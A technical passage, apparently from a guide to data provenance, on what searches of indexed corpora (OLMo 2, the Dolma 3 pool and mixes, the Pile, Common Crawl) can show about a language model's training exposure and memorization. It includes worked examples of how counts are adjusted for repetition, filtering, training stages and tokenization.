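A match doesn't show that the model learned the passage from the matching document. In the deletion experiment, all of the passages came from the training data, yet a model retrained without exact copies of them could still complete about 40%. The exact copies were not necessary for those passages, but they may have contributed in the original training, since a model can learn the same words from several sources at once.

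Most sentences in the training data also leave very little trace in the model. Nik Khah compared how well OLMo 2 and Pythia predicted the same 747 sentences from novels with how many copies of each sentence were in each model's pretraining data. If copies made a large difference, each sentence should be easier to predict for the model whose data contained more copies of it. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the rank correlation between differences in copies and differences in difficulty was −0.08 when sentences were compared only within the same book, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Differences in exposure explained less than 1% of the variation. Most of these sentences had tens of copies. Exposure seemed to matter more above about 1,000 copies, but those sentences were famous quotations, so both models' data contained many copies of them.

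In another test, Nik Khah replaced one word in a sentence with a near-synonym. The models preferred the original more than 90% of the time. This preference was about as strong for sentences with one copy in the pretraining data as for those with a hundred, so it probably reflected the original author's better choice of word rather than memorization.

Long matches can be much stronger evidence if researchers compare them with text the model can't have seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10 or 50. Half of the passages were from before the end of its training data, and half were from 2024, after it ended:

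| Length of continuation | Older passages reproduced | Newer passages reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.5% | About 1.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | One passage in 5,000 |

About a quarter of the 10-token matches could therefore be due to ordinary predictability. At 50 tokens, the comparison left almost no false matches, and the single newer passage contained text from before the cutoff. If a model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage from a short opening, this is strong evidence that it memorised that passage, or a close copy, from its training data.

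The string has to be unpredictable as well as long. The alphabet with a dash between letters can fill 50 tokens, but a model can continue it without having trained on any particular document. The prompt also mustn't contain the answer. When Cooper and colleagues put a passage in the prompt and asked the model to repeat it, the model succeeded with 70.1% of the older passages and 70.6% of the newer ones.

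The evidence still points to a passage and its close copies rather than to one document. As with OLMoTrace's matches, a single document is a very likely source only if the string occurs nowhere else and a careful search finds no variants.

A model's failure to produce a passage is weak evidence that the passage was missing from its training data, because a model can memorise text it almost never produces. Cooper and colleagues calculated how likely Llama 3.1 70B was to continue each part of *The Da Vinci Code* correctly, and compared the results with those for a later novel by the same author. By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% would be likely to appear within 100,000 attempts.

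### Membership and how a dataset was built

Liu and colleagues conclude that n-gram membership doesn't capture what people usually mean when they ask whether a text was in the training data. In slides on the same work, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) suggests thinking of membership as a region around a text instead of a single point. The region would include near-duplicates, paraphrases and other versions that help a model reproduce the text.

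Cooper and colleagues dispute that these results make verbatim completion unreliable evidence of training. They count a passage as a member if the training data contains any sequence within a chosen distance of it. Under that definition, many of the passages the model could still complete after exact matches were deleted would be members. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Liu and colleagues also found that completed passages were mostly either members under a looser definition or easy to predict, and they didn't manage to make a model reproduce a complex text using only unrelated, naturally occurring data.

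But they don't think a better measure of distance would solve the whole problem. Making the altered copies of the Lyles article required the article itself, so the program that produced them put information about it into the training data, whatever the finished text looked like. They therefore argue that a definition of membership has to consider where the data came from and how the developer processed it. Something similar could happen without intent to deceive, for instance if a developer translates or paraphrases web pages before training. An index of the finished dataset would contain only the new wording, so connecting it to the original pages would require the developer's records.

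## Where the indexed corpus differs from the training data

Few indexes hold exactly the text that a model trained on. After assembling a corpus, a developer may filter it, repeat some parts and skip others, or add more text in later stages of training. The index may also cover an earlier version of the corpus or a different corpus. For open models, researchers can often work out the size of the resulting error.

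### From counts to exposures

Exposure is the number of times a model met a string in training. An index gives the number of times the string occurs in a corpus, which can be higher or lower. If $c_s(x)$ is the count of string $x$ in slice $s$, and $r_s$ is the number of passes that training made over that slice, then

$$E(x) = \sum_s r_s\, c_s(x)$$

The number of passes, $r_s$, can be a fraction. If training used a random fifth of a slice, $r_s$ is 0.2 and the formula gives the expected exposure.

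In an invented example, a phrase occurs 100 times in slice A and 900 times in slice B. The developer uses A three times over but only a fifth of B:

| Slice | Count | Share of count | Passes | Exposures | Share of exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | 3 | 300 | 62.5% |
| B | 900 | 90% | 0.2 | 180 | 37.5% |

The phrase appeared more often in A than in B during training, but a researcher relying on the index would trace it to B and remove B first in a retraining test.

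The order changes because the developer used A 15 times as heavily as B, while B has only 9 times as many occurrences. B would have stayed ahead if

$$\frac{c_B}{c_A} > \frac{r_A}{r_B}$$

A researcher who doesn't know the exact number of passes can still trust a ranking if the ratio of the counts is larger than any plausible ratio of passes.

### The Dolma 3 pool and the Olmo 3 mixes

Olmo 3 shows how large that ratio can be. Ai2 released both a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens of cleaned text and the mixes that it sampled from the pool for training. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* begins with a notice that the pool precedes upsampling and mixing, and directs anyone interested in the training data to a mix instead. Ettinger and colleagues list the size of each source in the pool and in the larger mix. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the average number of passes:

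| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | Mix (billion tokens) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.68 |

If a phrase appeared the same number of times in the mathematical pages as in the ordinary web pages, the mathematical pages would account for about eight times as many of the model's exposures to it during training.

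The differences within the web pages are even larger than the averages show. The developers sorted these pages by topic and by the score of a quality classifier, then repeated the best and dropped the worst. In their example, the bottom 40% of the text is left out and the top 5% appears seven times, the most they allowed. A phrase that occurs 1,000 times in the pool could therefore appear 7,000 times in the training data or not at all. Ai2 names the pool's web files by topic and quality tier, so a researcher could count the phrase in each tier separately and weight the counts.

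The pool's download contains only the web pages and PDFs, with links to the other sources, so an index built from the download alone also omits those sources. They make up 2% of the pool's tokens but 10% of the mix, because the developers repeated code and mathematics the most. A phrase typical of code could look rare in such an index even if it appeared often in the training data.

The mix is a much better corpus to index than the pool. It lists 526 million code documents, compared with 167 million in the pool, so it apparently includes the repeated copies. Counts from an index of the mix would therefore come close to the number of times the model saw each n-gram in training. Ettinger and colleagues describe the released mixes as reconstructions of the data sampled during training, containing all the tokens the models trained on.

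It is also easy to choose the wrong mix, because sources list different ones for the 32B model. Ai2's notice lists the 6-trillion-token mix for both the 7B and 32B models, but the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists a 5.5-trillion-token mix for the 32B model. The smaller mix is probably right, because it matches the amount of pretraining that Ettinger and colleagues report for that model.

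Raw web text is a worse guide to repetition than the pool, because the developers removed most of the duplicates. They had 38.7 billion web documents after the first filters. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. They then cut repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, keeping at least one occurrence of each, which removed another 14% of the text. They did this separately in 57 parts of the corpus, so a few dozen copies of a long legal notice that appeared on 100,000 pages might remain, whereas an index of the raw pages would count all 100,000.

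An index of an earlier version of the training data can differ from the final version in entire sources. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) lists several sources that changed during the development of Olmo 3. The developers replaced the DCLM web pages with their own selection from Common Crawl, and also replaced the code and mathematics collections. OLMo 2's pretraining data, which is mostly DCLM, is therefore only a proxy for Olmo 3's.

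### Later stages of training

Researchers studying OLMo 2 can search an index of the pretraining data alone or indexes that cover every training stage for particular models. Nik Khah used the pretraining index to count sentences from novels, and notes that the counts leave out any copies in the short final stage. For strings that entered the data late, such as statements about OLMo 2's knowledge cutoff, whether a search finds the source can depend on which index is used.

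Even the indexes that cover every training stage undercount repeated text. When Liu and colleagues built them for OLMoTrace, they left out mid-training sources that already appeared in the pretraining data. This hardly affects a search for whether a string is present, because the pretraining copy is still in the index. But the count omits the times the model was trained on that text again in mid-training.

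The difference can be large for a rare sentence. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the models, describes mid-training mixes of about 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens, and the largest uses its Wikipedia text four times. Wikipedia is probably one of the sources missing from the mid-training part of the index. If so, a sentence that occurs once in Wikipedia and nowhere else has a count of 1 in the index, but a model trained on Wikipedia once in pretraining and then on the largest mix would have processed it five times.

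The correction also depends on the model. The developers trained OLMo 2 7B on the smallest mix and the 13B model on both larger mixes. They also ran the final stage several times from the same starting point and averaged the resulting weights. For the 7B model, the three runs used the same text in different orders. Adding up the exposures from all three would overcount, because each set of weights was trained on the text only once. If the runs used different mixes, the averaged model has no single exposure count for that stage.

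About 58% of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training data are synthetic, which mostly means that language models wrote or rewrote them. For example, the developers had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, and had Qwen3 rewrite mathematical web pages. A search for the original wording may therefore find nothing. The developers also split half of the mid-training code documents into three segments to train the model to fill in the middle one, so a string that crosses a split no longer occurs whole.

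### Two versions of the Pile

Even the name of a corpus may not be enough to identify the training data. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of models in the same eight sizes, one trained on the Pile and the other on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The original Pile has 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer, so the first set was trained on about 90% of it. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion, so the second set went through it about one and a half times.

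Infini-gram's public API has an index of the original Pile but not of the deduplicated copy. Suppose a sentence appears once in each of 500 near-identical documents and nowhere else, so its count in the index is 500. A standard Pythia model would have been trained on it about 450 times. If deduplication kept only one of those documents, a Pythia model trained on the deduplicated copy would have been trained on the sentence only once or twice, and the count of 500 would overstate its exposure by a factor of several hundred.

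The missing 10% matters much less for the standard models. If the unused part is random, a string that occurs once in the Pile has a 10% chance of being absent from the training data. With three independent copies, the chance is 0.1%. The missing share has to be calculated with the same tokenizer for the training data and the Pile. Infini-gram's index of the Pile has 383 billion tokens because the Llama-2 tokenizer splits the text into more tokens than Pythia's does. Dividing Pythia's 300 billion training tokens by that figure would wrongly suggest that the models were trained on only 78% of the Pile.

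Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to count with their data loader, the program that supplies the training batches in order. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) explains that the Pythia data consists of shuffled documents joined end to end, with no marker between them, and cut into sequences of 2,049 tokens. If a string of $k$ tokens falls at a random position, the chance that a cut divides it is about

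$$\frac{k-1}{2049}$$

The chance that a cut splits a string is 0.4% for a string of 10 tokens and 24% for one of 500. The cuts hardly affect counts of short phrases, but a long passage may never appear whole in training. They can also separate two names that occur far apart in a document, although Merullo and colleagues found that this made little difference overall.

For the deduplicated models, the second pass may cut the same documents into different sequences, so a passage split in the first pass may be whole in the second. Published batches also need checking. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* excludes Pythia 2.8B because that model's checkpoints may not match the published data order.

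### A corpus assembled separately

The errors are harder to limit when the indexed corpus and the training data come from separate projects. Nik Khah counted the same 747 sentences from six novels in OLMo 2's pretraining data and in the Pile, and the counts had a rank correlation of only 0.15. OLMo 2's data is about 12 times as large, but adjusting for size would not have fixed the disagreement. For example, a sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo 2's data and 10 times in the Pile, while one from the *Sherlock Holmes* stories appeared 5 times and 14 times. A researcher who used the Pile to guess which of these two sentences appeared more often in OLMo 2's data would guess wrong.

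The ratio of the two counts varied by a factor of 27 between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the sentences. For 12 famous lines, such as the openings of well-known novels, it varied by a factor of only 6, and all 12 were more common in OLMo 2's data. Counts from stand-in corpora thus seem to agree better for famous text, though 12 lines is a small sample. They also agree well for short n-grams of ordinary English, which is why swapping corpora barely changed the fit with next-word predictions.

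Whether a search result holds for the training data depends on how the indexed corpus overlaps with that data. The Dolma 3 pool contains essentially all of Olmo 3's pretraining text, along with much that the developers discarded. A string missing from the complete pool is therefore missing from the pretraining data, but a match may come from a discarded page. OLMo 2's pretraining index covers only part of what the finished models trained on, so a match shows that the string was in the data, but a zero count doesn't rule out that it appeared in a later stage. OpenWebText only partly overlaps with GPT-2's real training data, so neither a match nor a zero count is certain to hold for that data.

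The table applies this reasoning to each kind of mismatch, taken one at a time. It concerns exact strings and assumes that the query itself worked:

| Mismatch | Does a match show the model saw the string? | Does a zero show it didn't? | Does the ranking of slices hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different corpus | No | No | Only as a hypothesis |
| Earlier version | Only if the developer kept the text | No | Only among sources that stayed the same |
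| Filtering or deduplication after indexing | Not with certainty | Yes | Not if one slice lost many more matches |
| Only part of a slice used | Probably, if there are several independent copies | Yes | If the lead in counts exceeds the ratio of passes |
| Repeated passes | Yes | Yes | If the lead in counts exceeds the ratio of passes |
| Later stages missing | Yes | Only for the indexed stages | Only for the indexed stages |
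| Another tokenizer | Yes | Only after a search for variants | Usually, if all the counts use the same tokenizer |
| Documents cut into sequences | Almost always, for short strings | Yes | Usually, for short strings |

A tokenizer mismatch is the easiest to avoid, because infini-gram mini doesn't use a tokenizer. But it counts character strings rather than a model's tokens.

### Searching open text to study a closed model

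When a company keeps its training data secret, researchers have to use a stand-in. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* describes open datasets as "some proxy" for the data behind the leading models. It argues that an index of all of Common Crawl would help people understand a large part of the pretraining data of most models, including proprietary ones.

Common Crawl is a reasonable stand-in for the raw material, but developers discard most of it. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and had 9.7 billion left after filtering and deduplication, less than 4%. Another company would probably keep a different selection. Finding a phrase on one obscure page in Common Crawl is therefore weak evidence that any particular model trained on that page. A phrase on thousands of varied pages is much more likely to have survived filtering in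 some form.

A search can show that a string was public before a model's training data ended, which makes the web a possible source, but the snapshot dates matter. The Common Crawl snapshots in infini-gram mini are from 2025, while the Common Crawl text in Olmo 3's pretraining data ends in December 2024. Many of the same pages appear in both periods, but Olmo 3's Common Crawl text includes none of the 2025 snapshots. A phrase in a 2025 snapshot may also have come from a language model, in which case the match reflects the model's influence on the web.

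Open text is more useful for estimating how common ordinary words are. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a public corpus to estimate token frequencies in a model's secret data:

$$p(x) = \frac{\mathrm{cnt}(x) + 1}{N' + |V|}$$

Here $N'$ is the size of the public corpus in tokens and $|V|$ is the size of the model's vocabulary. Adding 1 to each count prevents a frequency of zero. The estimate should work reasonably well for common words, but every token missing from the public corpus gets the same value, whether the secret data contains it a million times or never. The method therefore helps little with glitch tokens, because researchers studying them want to know that difference.

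Xu and colleagues searched Common Crawl for leaked test questions. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and classed it as "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings occurred in the corpus. Several widely used tests were heavily contaminated, with a rate of up to 40% for the reading test SQuAD. Xu and colleagues conclude that training on such text could inflate models' scores. However, developers may remove test questions before training, as Ettinger and colleagues tried to do for Olmo 3's mid-training data.

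A search of open text can't establish that a closed model trained on a string, how often the string appeared in its training data, or which part of that data contained most of the occurrences. The comparison between Llama-2's writing and the Pile had the same limits. A count of zero also can't establish that the string was absent, since the company may have used licensed, private or synthetic text. If the model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage, that is better evidence of training on it than any number of matches on the web.

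### From a stand-in corpus to the exact data

A stand-in corpus is still a good place to start, because a search takes milliseconds and can help researchers choose which slices to examine. Suppose Pythia 6.9B often produces the invented phrase "here be wombats", and a researcher suspects it comes from code comments.

The researcher should first choose at least two indexes that share little text, such as those of the Pile and OLMo 2's data, and check that each returns matches for a sentence it is known to contain. The researcher should then search both for the phrase. If the phrase is much more frequent per billion tokens in code than in other text in both indexes, the suspicion is worth pursuing. If this is true in only one, the researcher should read the matching documents, since a single file copied into hundreds of projects could explain the difference.

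The next check is whether plausible differences in repetition would change the ranking of slices. Suppose the Pile has 600 matches in code and 150 in web pages. The standard Pythia models trained on less than one pass through the Pile, in shuffled order, so the developers' sampling should leave the ratio of exposures close to four to one. Olmo 3's developers used code about 5.4 times as heavily as web pages, so the same counts in its pool would give a ratio of about 22 to 1. If the pool instead had four times as many matches in web pages as in code, code would still have supplied slightly more of the exposures.

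The researcher can then count the phrase again in the training batches and trace each match to its document to find which slice it came from. The order of the batches can also provide evidence against a suspected source. If a checkpoint from step 20,000 already gives the phrase a high probability but the phrase first appears in the batches at step 60,000, the model must have learned to produce it from other training text.

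The researcher can make a claim about the model's exposure only after this recount, such as "the phrase appeared about 675 times in Pythia 6.9B's training data, and about 540 of these were in code". If the developer has released the mix but not the batches, an index of the mix supports a similar claim, with less certainty about the order of the text and where it was cut. If the developer has released neither, the claim should be about the corpus searched, for example "the phrase is four times as common in the Pile's code as in its web pages".
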